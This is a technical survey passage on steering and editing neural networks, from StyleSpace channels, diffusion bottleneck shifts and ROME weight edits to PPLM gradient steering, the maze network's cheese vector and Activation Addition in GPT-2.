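To find a channel for grey hair, say, a user needs only 10 to 30 pictures of grey-haired people. For each picture and channel, the program computes δ, the number of standard deviations by which the style parameter differs from its average over all faces. It then ranks the channels by

θ = |mean of δ| / (standard deviation of δ).

If δ is 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 in three pictures, θ is about 12 (mean 2, standard deviation 0.16). If δ is 3, 1 and −1, θ is only 0.6 (mean 1, standard deviation 1.6). The method starts with a difference of averages, as with attribute vectors, but then keeps only one coordinate. That should remove much of the entanglement if one coordinate is enough.

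Of the 26 attributes, 16 had at least one channel that changed them alone. With 1,000 examples per attribute, the top-ranked channel worked for 14 of these 16. Gender and grey hair each had exactly one such channel. The other ten attributes, including youth, chubbiness and high cheekbones, had none. InterFaceGAN also could not separate age from glasses in the first StyleGAN, perhaps because age involves several changes that no single number could make.

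#### Measuring side effects

Wu and colleagues also introduced a measure of side effects, Attribute Dependency. A program edits a picture until a classifier's score for the target attribute has changed by a set amount, then averages the changes in the scores for all the other attributes, measured in standard deviations. If an edit for grey hair changes three other scores by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its Attribute Dependency is 0.2. Fixing the change in the target makes the comparison between edits fair, because otherwise the weakest edit would rank best.

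Changing a single channel had smaller side effects than using a GANSpace or InterFaceGAN direction to edit gender, grey hair or lipstick, at every strength tested. In the example pictures, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, and its lipstick edit sometimes made the face look like another person. But the researchers chose three attributes for which all the methods had a direction, so the comparison leaves out the ten attributes that single channels could not handle.

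Editing a real photograph requires first finding the style parameters that reproduce it. Searching over all of them reproduced the photograph more accurately than searching for a single w, but edits of the result looked less natural. There are so many parameters that the search can end at a combination the generator would never produce from a code. The researchers avoided this by training an encoder to supply a good starting point and searching only briefly from there.

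### Shifting the bottleneck of a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, 1,000 of them in the work described here. At each step, a network takes the current noisy image and predicts the noise in it. The program uses this prediction twice. It subtracts the noise to get P, an estimate of the finished picture, and then puts most of the noise back through a second term, D. The next image is

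x′ = cP + D,

where c is a fixed number for each step. In the version without extra randomness, it is also possible to run the process backwards and recover, almost exactly, the noise that leads to a given photograph. This gives diffusion models an advantage over GANs for editing photographs.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for a good place to edit such a model without retraining it. Changing the initial noise distorts the picture or changes the wrong thing. Changing the predicted noise at each step does almost nothing, because the prediction is used in both cP and D, and the two changes nearly cancel. For example, at a step where noise makes up half of the image's variance and the step size is 0.001, adding 1 to the predicted noise lowers cP by 0.7075 and raises D by 0.7068, so the next image changes by only 0.0007. Kwon and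 colleagues therefore change the prediction only in P.

The edit happens deeper in the network, which is a U-Net. A U-Net shrinks the image to a small grid with many feature maps and then enlarges it again, while extra connections carry fine detail past the middle. The paper calls the activations on the smallest grid, the bottleneck, h-space. The edit adds a shift Δh to these activations, just as steering adds a vector to the residual stream.

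The shift, Δh, is learned from text descriptions instead of labelled photographs, using CLIP, a model that turns both images and captions into vectors. Training adjusts Δh so that, in CLIP's space, the change from the original picture to the edited one points in the same direction as the change from "face" to "smiling face". A penalty discourages other changes to the picture. In most of the experiments, a small extra network computes Δh from the current bottleneck activations. Training this network used 1,000 images and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

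#### Which steps to edit

The edit applies only to the early steps, which settle what the picture contains. The later steps fill in detail. Kwon and colleagues measure how different P looks from the original photograph as the steps proceed, and they stop editing once the difference has fallen to 0.33. By that point P shows nearly everything in the photograph. They edit for more steps when the change is large, such as turning a face into a Pixar character, than when they add a smile. The remaining steps run as usual, except that they add some fresh random noise near the end, which improves the picture's quality.

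#### Why one shift works for many images

A bottleneck shift that the researchers had optimised to make one face smile also made other faces smile. When they instead optimised a shift to the predicted noise for one face, it distorted other faces. Averaging the bottleneck shifts of 20 images gave nearly the same results as computing one for each image, and so did using a single average for all the edited steps. Increasing the shift's strength made the smile bigger, and a negative strength reversed the effect even though the researchers had not trained with negative strengths.

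Kwon and colleagues point to the bottleneck's coarse grid and high-level content. Fine detail bypasses the bottleneck, so a shift there can leave most of that detail unchanged. They also added random vectors of the same length as the smile shift, and the images changed only slightly and still looked realistic. So the layers after the bottleneck generally produce realistic images from nearby values, and a shift that works for one face is unlikely to ruin another.

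The alignment of the photographs probably also helps. Like DFI's vector, Δh has a separate value for every position on the grid, and in CelebA-HQ the mouth is always in about the same place. There are also few pictures of one shift working on several images. In the larger test, 80 people compared the edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. They preferred the bottleneck edits in 95% of cases for ordinary facial attributes and in 63% for changes unlike anything in the training photographs. However, that test compared complete methods and didn't measure how well a fixed shift transfers between images.

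*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) confirms part of this. Adding a difference vector for smiling at the bottleneck made a face smile, as it does with latent codes. But the paper found that the edit works even without treating P and D differently, though treating them differently makes the effect stronger. The cancellation is evidently less of an obstacle than it seemed. Kwon's proof covers a single step, and tiny changes can add up over hundreds of steps.

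Kwon and colleagues say their edits change the main object but seldom the overall style or the surroundings. This limit may come from how they trained the shifts, since *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses bottleneck shifts to give pictures a particular artist's style. *FLUID* (2025) uses such shifts, rather than GAN codes, to disguise people's identities in photographs, because a diffusion model reproduces the original photograph more faithfully. But *SCALEX* (2025) says reusable directions are harder to find in diffusion models than in GANs, because diffusion models work in many steps and take several kinds of input.

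### Learning new units

Adding a door took 20 units, and ten facial attributes had no channel of their own, so a network's units apparently don't always correspond to concepts people have names for. A more recent approach uses a sparse autoencoder to learn a better set of units, and researchers have applied it to both diffusion models and language models.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits the activations at one point of a larger one into a few directions, like Goh's atoms, but computes the amounts directly instead of searching for them. If the amount of direction d is x and the researcher wants it to be x′, the edit is

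h′ = h + (x′ − x)d.

For example, if an activation contains 3d, where d is a direction for trees, subtracting 3d ablates the direction, and adding 3d inserts it where it is absent. The researcher can make either edit at a single grid position, as with the door units, and only at some denoising steps.

Each edit adds a vector whose strength depends on how much of the direction is already present in the activations. The method finds directions without labels and needs labels only to name them. Naming a direction from the pictures that activate it most can lead to the same mistake people made with the sofa and the ceiling. Later layers may also suppress the edit's effect.

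### Treating weights as a memory

*A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) connects the failed attempts to add doors to the sky with Bau's next project. If a generator has learned rules about where objects belong, it might be possible to change those rules. Bau, Liu and colleagues did this in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) by editing the weights of one layer.

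They treat the layer as a memory. Its input at one position of the grid is a key k, and its output is a value v, with

v ≈ Wk,

where W is the table of the layer's weights. In a church generator, the key might stand for "top of a tower" and the value for the shapes that make up a spire. To get a tree there instead, W must give a new value v* for that key and change as little as possible for all the others.

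Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 2). The key (1, 0) then gives the value (3, 1), and the key (0, 1) gives (0, 2). To make the first key give (5, 4), which is (2, 3) more than before, we can add (2, 3) to the first column of W, which changes the rows to (5, 0) and (4, 2). The second key still gives (0, 2).

Real keys are rarely at right angles like these. The general formula is

W′ = W + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k*.

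Here k* is the key to change, and C records which features tend to occur together in the layer's ordinary keys. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns d away from features that many other keys share. Λ is the vector that produces the desired new value, which was (2, 3) in the example. A generator's layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues find Λ by a short search while keeping d fixed.

A user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another and marks a few similar places where the change should also apply. The calculation takes about eight seconds. The researchers used this method to make the generator put hats on horses and trees on towers in every picture it drew afterwards. When they replaced domes with spires, 92% of the dome pixels changed correctly, compared with 41% when they retrained all the weights on the same example. Trees were harder, with 49% for the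 edit and 10% for retraining.

#### Ablation against a weight edit

They also compared the method with ablation. Their church generator sometimes drew watermarks, which it had learned from stock photographs. These are the numbers of watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

| Edit | In the middle | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
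| Weight edit | 0 | 0 |

Setting 60 units to zero also began to distort the churches. The weight edit did not, although its target came from ablation. The target was one image from which ablating 30 units had removed the watermark, and the edit extended that result to the rest. A unit that helps to draw watermarks presumably helps to draw other things too, and ablation removes it everywhere, whereas the weight edit changes the layer's output only to the extent that the input resembles the key.

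The paper ends by suggesting that it would be attractive to rewrite rules in other kinds of model, and names GPT-3.

### From church towers to the Space Needle

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) directly influenced work on other networks. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the method to image classifiers. Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the same view to facts in language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and credited the 2020 paper for the way to insert a new key and value. David Bau is also an author of the 2020 paper. The 2022 method is called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and its main experiments use GPT-2-XL, the model that Turner and colleagues later steered.

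Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model normally predicts "Seattle". Meng and colleagues ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. They then repeated the noisy run but restored a single activation to its original value, to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

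Much of this effect came from the MLPs, small two-layer networks inside each transformer layer that process one position at a time. Restoring an MLP's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and then tried to change one of these facts.

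To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on "Space Needle" after 50 different random openings and averages the activations inside one MLP at the last token of the name. This is the key k*.
2. It searches for a vector v* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's other predictions about the Space Needle, such as what kind of thing it is, close to what they were.
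3. It changes the MLP's second set of weights with the same formula as in the church generator, so that k* now produces v*. This part of an MLP is linear, so no search for Λ is needed.

On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer scored 99.6%, so this result alone does not favour ROME. But on rephrased questions, the retrained model gave the new answer only 47.2% of the time, which suggests it had mostly learned the wording. *CounterMoral* (2026) still uses ROME on GPT-2-XL to test whether editing can change a model's moral judgements.

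ROME uses activation edits to find the right layer and value, but then changes the model's weights. This line of work from image generators to language models therefore leads to model editing rather than steering vectors.

The two are closer in form than that makes them sound. With the new weights, the MLP's output for any key k is

W′k = Wk + (d·k)Λ.

The edit adds the vector Λ with strength d·k, which is largest when the text is about the Space Needle and should be close to zero for most other subjects. Ordinary steering uses the same strength whatever the text is about.

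## Steering by gradient search, first in images and then in text

Gradient search computes a new edit for each output, whereas an attribute vector is computed beforehand. The search runs a frozen network, scores its output with a second network and follows the gradient to activations that raise the score. DFI also followed gradients, but only to find an image with given features, while the methods below use them to find the edit itself.

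### A generator and a replaceable classifier

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used such a search to draw any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Their system, PPGN, has a generator G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a picture of 227 by 227 pixels. The researchers trained G to reconstruct photographs from the features in a late layer of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. A second network, C, gives the probability that a picture shows, say, a volcano. The program starts from a random code and repeatedly replaces it with

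h′ = h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂∇log C(G(h)) + noise,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to h and the ε's set the sizes of the steps.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of a code given the label "volcano" is proportional to p(h), how plausible the code is regardless of label, times the probability of the label given the code. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor contributes its own gradient.

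The ε₁ term supplies the gradient for plausibility. R is an autoencoder, and if training teaches such a network to remove noise, the correction it makes points towards more likely inputs. For example, take numbers from a standard normal distribution and add noise with variance 0.01. The best guess at the original number is the noisy one divided by 1.01, which turns 2 into 1.98. Dividing the correction, −0.02, by the noise variance gives −2, the slope of the log-probability at 2. (In the best version of PPGN, R draws the picture and reads its features back with AlexNet. The researchers trained that version without noise, so the theory applies only loosely.)

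Each term guards against a different failure:

- Without a realism term, a search over pixels ends at "fooling" images, which are unrecognisable to people but get high scores from the classifier. Searching over codes already reduces this risk, because G mostly draws realistic pictures.
- Without the classifier term, nothing would pull the picture towards a volcano. Making the realism term too strong has a similar effect and gives generic pictures.
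- Without noise, a search can settle on the same picture every time. An earlier version of the method drew cardoons, a relative of the artichoke, almost always as a close-up of one plant on a green background.

This last explanation fits the experiments poorly. The best noise setting was 10⁻¹⁷, practically zero, and larger amounts often made the pictures worse. When Nguyen and colleagues added the same tiny amount of noise to the earlier method, it still got stuck, but adding the realism term made it move from one planetarium to another. Most of the extra variety therefore seems to come from the realism term.

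Another ImageNet classifier gave the intended label to 59.6% of PPGN's pictures, compared with 76.1% of real photographs and 10.1% of pictures from an earlier generator. The earlier generator's pictures were smaller, but PPGN still scored 54.8% when its pictures were shrunk to the same size. PPGN's pictures were less varied than real ones. Its accuracy may also slightly overstate the pictures' quality, since a search that raises one classifier's score could raise a similar classifier's score without making the picture look better to people.

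#### Swapping the classifier

C can be any network that computes a differentiable score for a picture. The generator G was trained only to turn features into pictures and is combined with C only during the search, so C can be replaced without retraining G. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the ImageNet classifier with one for 205 kinds of scene, PPGN drew alleys and hotel rooms, although neither was a category in G's training data.

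Replacing the classifier with a captioning network let the system draw from a description. It could distinguish a red car from a blue one, but the pictures were worse than those made from category labels. It did badly on people and giraffes, which are not ImageNet categories, and some results were fooling images, which scored highly for the caption without looking like what it described. Changing the classifier changes the target of the search, but the images are still limited by what G learned in training.

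### The same method for text

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, applied this method to a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. In their introduction, they describe PPGN, propose a language version "in a similar manner" and credit PPGN's sampler as the inspiration for following gradients in latent space. The papers share one author, Jason Yosinski, who was last author of the PPGN paper and co-senior author of the language-model paper. The other senior author of the language-model paper, Rosanne Liu, commented on drafts of the PPGN paper, according to its acknowledgements.

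GPT-2 has no single code for a whole text, so the researchers edited the keys and values of attention instead. These are different from the keys and values in ROME. At each layer, GPT-2 computes a key and a value for every token, and later tokens use the key to compute how much of the value to take. Programs usually store these vectors to avoid recomputing them. Everything that earlier tokens contribute to the next prediction passes through these stored vectors, so changing them amounts to reinterpreting the text so far.

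Suppose the text begins "The potato" and the topic is science. For each new token, PPLM does the following:

1. GPT-2 predicts the next token, and an attribute model scores the prediction. The simplest attribute model is a list of words such as "atom" and "laboratory", and its score is the logarithm of their total probability.
2. The program computes the gradient g of this score with respect to the stored keys and values H, and updates the edit ΔH to ΔH + αg/‖g‖^γ. The denominator keeps the size of the step under control. This step happens three times for topics and ten times for sentiment.
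3. During these updates, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 discourages next-token probabilities that differ much from the unedited model's.
4. GPT-2 runs again with the edited keys and values. The program combines the new probabilities p̃ with the original ones p, typically as p̃^0.9 × p^0.1, and rescales them to add up to 1.
5. It draws the next token at random from the ten most likely and starts again.

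The combination in step 4 penalises words that have a low probability under the original model. For example, if the edit gives two words a probability of 0.1 each, and their original probabilities were 0.001 and 0.00000001, their new weights are 0.063 and 0.020 before rescaling.

For sentiment, the attribute model is a linear classifier with about 1,000 weights per attribute, applied to the average of GPT-2's output vectors. The classifier must also account for the next token. Because a random draw has no gradient, the program feeds in an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

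Most parts have a counterpart in PPGN:

| Role | PPGN | PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Image generator | GPT-2 |
| What the search edits | Latent code | Stored keys and values |
| What defines the target | Classifier or captioning network | Word list or small classifier |
| What keeps the output realistic | Step towards the autoencoder's output | KL penalty and mixing with the original probabilities |
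| Source of randomness | Random starting code and noise in the update | Random choice of each token |

PPLM differs most from PPGN in timing. PPGN can spend 200 steps on one picture, and its classifier scores the whole picture at each step. PPLM makes a few updates, then chooses a token that it never revises, so it cannot plan a positive ending for a paragraph.

PPLM also resembles TCAV, which measures the slope of a score along a chosen direction. PPLM instead moves along the gradient, the direction in which the slope is steepest.

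### How well it controlled the text

Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradient edit with and without a simpler technique, which generates ten texts and keeps the ones that the attribute model scores highest. Nine paid annotators judged whether the texts matched the intended topic or sentiment and rated their fluency from 1 to 5:

| Method | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
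| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Selection only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient edit only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the improvement came from the edit. For sentiment, choosing among ten unedited texts worked as well as editing and produced more fluent writing, because negative sentences are common enough in GPT-2's ordinary output that ten attempts often include one. Combining editing with selection worked far better than either alone.

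The automatic measures agree with the human ratings in direction but show smaller differences. A separate sentiment classifier judged 52.2% of plain GPT-2's texts and 78.8% of the full method's to have the intended sentiment. Perplexity, which is lower when another language model finds a text more predictable, rose only from 39.9 to 44.0 for topics and from 42.1 to 46.6 for sentiment. It did not reflect the largest drop in fluency, which occurred in the sentiment texts edited without selection. People rated these texts much less fluent than plain GPT-2's, but their perplexity was slightly lower.

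In direct comparisons, PPLM performed about as well as CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained from the start to respond to control codes. PPLM scored 56.0% on topics and 70.0% on sentiment, while CTRL scored 50.0% on topics and 76.7% on sentiment. Success varied by topic, from 27% for military texts to 69% for politics.

The researchers also used a toxicity classifier, following its gradient to reduce toxicity. With prompts designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary prompts naming one of three ethnic or religious groups, the share started at 8% to 12%, and for one group it rose from 8% to 10%.

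#### When the steps are too large

With the science word list, texts about the potato stayed readable as the step size α rose from 0.0001 to 0.04. At 0.05, the text turned into "experiment experiment experiment". This resembles a fooling image, since repeating a listed word scores very well but produces useless text. Stopping the edits after 20 tokens greatly reduced the repetition, presumably because the topic was established by then and GPT-2 could continue without them.

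#### Editing activations or probabilities

A simpler way to steer towards a word list is to raise the probabilities of its words directly. In Dathathri's comparison, 35.7% of texts produced this way were on topic, against 47.8% for PPLM. The researchers conclude that editing activations works better than reweighting the output probabilities, partly because it also brings in related words that are not on the list. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any listed word.

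It seems that reweighting the output does badly when the scorer is a bare word list, but can do well with a better scorer. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reweights the output with a small language model trained to write in either of two styles, such as positive and negative. For every possible next token, it compares the token's probability under the two styles and favours tokens typical of the desired one. In the paper's own tests, this controlled sentiment slightly better than PPLM.

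### The cost of each token

PPLM runs GPT-2 forwards and backwards for every update, then forwards again to get the final prediction. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) estimates that PPLM with a single update takes four times the computation of plain GPT-2, because a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. By the same count, the three updates used for topics take 10 times the computation of plain GPT-2, and the ten used for sentiment take 31 times.

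Krause and colleagues timed PPLM on GPT-2-XL with ten updates. It took 3.116 seconds per token, about 52 times as long as the 0.060 seconds for plain GPT-2-XL. A 256-token text would take over 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. They had a reason to show PPLM at its slowest, since they were comparing it with their own method, which took 0.095 seconds per token. But Dathathri and colleagues also used ten updates for sentiment, and the number of passes through the model already accounts for much of the difference.

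### One optimised vector per sentence

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) also used gradients, but to find a single vector that makes GPT-2 write one particular sentence. They name PPLM among the successes that led them to edit hidden activations. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers.

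For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, the method starts from a random vector z of 768 numbers and adjusts it, in up to 500 steps, to maximise

Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z).

The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and added the vector z to its activations at a chosen layer. To test a vector, they gave GPT-2 only a start token and z, and took the most likely next token at each step. They compared the output with the target sentence using BLEU, which checks for matching short runs of words and reaches 100 for an exact match.

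They tried this on 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The layer made a large difference:

| Where the vector goes | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings, every position | 34.0 |
| Layer 6, every position | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, first position only | 99.8 |
| Just before the output, every position | 6.7 |

When the vector is in the first position only, later tokens have to get its information through attention. This works almost perfectly, which helps explain why editing stored keys and values gives PPLM so much control.

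Exact recovery is less remarkable than it sounds, however, because a vector is large enough to store the sentence itself. Subramani and colleagues calculate that a vector takes up 1,536 bytes, while a 128-word sentence takes about 896 as plain text. To check whether the vectors were only storing text, they also optimised vectors for sentences with their words shuffled and for random strings of tokens. Recovery was worse for shuffled sentences and worst for random strings, so the vectors must rely partly on what GPT-2 has learned about language. Shorter vectors also recovered sentences less accurately, with a BLEU score of 83 for vectors of 384 numbers and 43 for vectors of 192.

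#### Sentiment by arithmetic

GPT-2 has no encoder, so the researchers use the search to find a vector for each sentence. They can then edit that vector as Larsen and colleagues edited faces. They computed the difference between the mean vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp restaurant reviews, and added λ times this difference to the vector of a new sentence.

At λ = 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". At λ = 1, this sentence and most of the other printed examples had not changed. Turning positive sentences negative was harder. "The taste is excellent!" first became a repetitive string about a bitter taste, then at λ = 2 became "the taste is unpleasant". Some edits lost the content altogether. A sentence about finding good local spots when travelling became "it was always going to be a long time".

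The steering method balanced changing the sentiment against keeping the rest of the sentence about as well as several autoencoders built for such edits, even though its language model had not been trained to have a latent space of sentences. Methods borrowed from machine translation did clearly better. The steering method remained competitive with only ten examples of each sentiment.

#### Between and around the vectors

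The researchers also interpolated linearly between the vectors of two random sentences, in steps of 0.1. One path began at "all was hot and good" and ended at a complaint about a bland turkey sandwich. At 0.7 of the way along, GPT-2 generated a sentence calling the sandwich "pretty darn good", which combines the content of one sentence with the sentiment of the other. A second path, from a sentence about a restaurant called Four Peaks to a remark about being young, produced the phrase "four years ago" along the way.

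These intermediate results are better than Goh's captions, which tended to jump from one sentence to the other. But the text still changes in jumps, and several neighbouring points often give the same sentence. Each sentence seems to occupy a small region of the space, which would also explain why a weak sentiment edit had no effect. Two printed paths are also little evidence that the whole space is smooth.

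Another test suggests that it is not. Subramani and colleagues took 4,000 sentence vectors, measured the mean and spread of each component, and drew 24 new vectors with the same means and spreads. Only 5 produced full sentences, while the rest produced single words or fragments, such as "kitchen" and "nomnomnom". This is a harsh test, because drawing each component independently ignores how the components vary together. A VAE would probably have done better because of the KL term in its training.

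### Searching or adding a fixed vector

Gradient search is more flexible than a precomputed vector. PPLM can work from a word list without training data, combine several attribute models at different strengths, and adapt its edit to the text so far. With word lists, it takes smaller steps where a listed word is unlikely to fit. A precomputed vector adds the same numbers whether the text so far is "The potato" or "The president of the country".

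Adding a fixed vector takes far less computation, though. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, adding one to the residual stream takes 1,600 additions per position, and the vector has to be found only once. These savings are important for a model that writes millions of texts, and computing a new edit each time may add little if the best edit hardly varies. In the diffusion model of Kwon and colleagues, the average of 20 shifts worked nearly as well as a separate shift for each face. PPLM's published tests do not include such an average, so it is unclear how much of its control depends on computing a new edit for every token.

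A gradient search can raise its score through any weakness in its scorer, so its objective needs extra terms to keep the output realistic. A difference of means avoids this problem because it uses no scorer, but it also includes any other differences between the two groups of examples.

A successful search is limited evidence about how a model represents something. Subramani and colleagues adjusted a vector of 768 numbers until GPT-2 produced a chosen sentence, which shows that such a vector exists. But GPT-2 may never compute a similar vector when it reads that sentence. PPLM has a similar limitation because it searches for any change that raises the score, and that change need not resemble the activations of naturally positive text.

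Some steering vectors, such as Turner's "Love" minus "Hate", are computed from the model's own activations on contrasting texts, without an optimiser adjusting the numbers to produce the desired output. If adding such a vector works, the difference between those activations must have some connection with the later layers' output. Choosing the layer and strength by trial and error weakens this argument somewhat, but leaves much less room for fitting than optimising 768 numbers does.

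Subramani's sentiment edit falls between these cases. The search fitted each vector to a sentence without using the sentiment labels, so the averages might not have differed in a useful direction. They did, which is evidence of linear structure in how GPT-2 responds to added vectors. This doesn't establish whether the same structure exists in the activations GPT-2 computes from ordinary text.

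## From a maze-solving vision network to GPT-2

The subtraction behind Turner's "Love" minus "Hate" vector had already worked on a small vision network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, describe those experiments. Three of the six authors, including Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, also worked on GPT-2. (The maze paper came out two months after the first version of the GPT-2 paper, but the maze experiments came first.)

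### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training makes those that lead to a reward more likely. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. At every step it takes in a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and, much like an image classifier, gives a probability for each of five options: moving in one of four directions or staying put.

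During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues ran the network on 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the decision square or to the corner.

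### Subtracting the cheese vector

The researchers edited a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 feature maps of 16 by 16 positions, or 32,768 activations. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at its starting square. Like White's photographs and their blurred copies, the two pictures form a contrast pair that differs in only one attribute. The researchers subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took.

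Subtracting the vector is bound to work at the starting square. The vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese there, so subtracting it from the activations with cheese gives the later layers exactly what they would receive in a maze with no cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change and the vector no longer exactly matches the difference the cheese makes. For example, suppose the layer had only two activations, which at the starting square are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so that the vector is (1, 1). If the activations at another square are (4, 1) with cheese and (2, 1) without, subtracting the vector gives (3, 0) instead of (2, 1). Whether the mouse ignores the cheese there depends on how the later layers respond to (3, 0).

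The mouse mostly ignored the cheese. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers about as large as those in the cheese vector made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the network in an arbitrary direction.

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, and Mini and colleagues found that changing its strength made no appreciable difference. If the vector had represented a general desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more eager to reach the cheese.

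The vector's behaviour in other mazes suggests that it instead represents "cheese at this spot". In a maze with different walls, it worked when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position but had no effect when the cheese was further away. In several mazes, subtracting the vector led to the same moves as deleting the cheese from the picture, though in a few it did not. This interpretation would also explain why adding the vector does so little, since the network already detects the cheese.

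DFI's moustache vector was also tied to positions on the grid, but its users could align the faces. The cheese's location varies between mazes and can't be aligned this way, so each position needs its own vector.

In a blog post, Turner reports that the method also worked on 13 of the other 14 networks in the same series, which had trained with the cheese in corner areas of different sizes. He calls one of the 13 ambiguous, and in the network where the method failed, the mouse had not gone out of its way for cheese even before the edit. Before looking at the results, he had given an 80% chance that the method would work on at least seven. He judged success from maps of the mouse's moves and did not measure the effect in each network.

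### Adding a top-right vector

Turner had already tried and failed to find other vectors for the maze network. His next attempt used an observation by Peli Grietzer, a co-author, that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when an open path leads closer to the extreme corner. Turner opened such a path in a maze, ran the network on the new and the original version, and subtracted the original's activations from the new ones. (One formula in the paper has the two mazes the other way round, but the paper's appendix and Turner's post agree on this order.)

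Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. The cheese vector, by contrast, worked only when subtracted. Turner says he does not know why. One possibility is that the edit can't remove something that is absent or usefully add something already present. In a maze with no path to the extreme corner, there may be little for subtraction to remove.

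The top-right vector transferred between mazes more easily than the cheese vector, but not perfectly. In Turner's examples, a vector from one maze drew the mouse to the corner of a second maze, but in a third it seemed to make the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a large one, which suggests the vector contains some information about where the corner was on the original grid. Smaller mazes were also usually harder to influence.

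The researchers combined the two vectors by subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same layer. The mouse then ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The researchers had thought the two edits might interfere. They illustrate the result with one maze and say only that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere, so it is unclear how often the combination works.

### Moving the mouse with one activation

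The cheese vector also helped the team find 11 channels, out of 128, that had high values wherever the cheese was. To test these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels evidently carry information about where the cheese is, and perhaps a little about other things.

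The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. This closely resembles activating door units at one position in a picture of a church. As with the doors, the result depended on position, and the mouse was harder to attract to squares far from its usual path to the top right.

They scored this control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps on the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Even if every step has a probability of 0.695, the mouse completes a ten-step path without a detour only about 3% of the time, though it may still arrive by a longer route.

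### Activation Addition, step by step

Even with the maze results, success with language models seemed uncertain. Turner had given a 60% chance that such vectors could quickly change what influences a language model's decisions. In early March 2023 he lowered this to 35%, then raised it to 65% a few days later, after further maze results and after learning about related work. He asked readers to make their own predictions for several vectors, including "love" and "speaking French". The love vector became the best-known example. The team looked for a French vector for about an hour without finding one.

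Turner and colleagues call the language-model version Activation Addition. It has six steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate". If one has fewer tokens, pad it with spaces.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the difference by a strength c.
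5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the chosen layer, and add the result to the residual stream at the first few positions.
6. Let the run continue and generate text as usual.

At each position i that the two prompts cover, the edit is

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + c(h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ),

where h⁺ comes from the prompt with the property and h⁻ from the other. The steering vector is therefore really a short list of vectors, one for each position.

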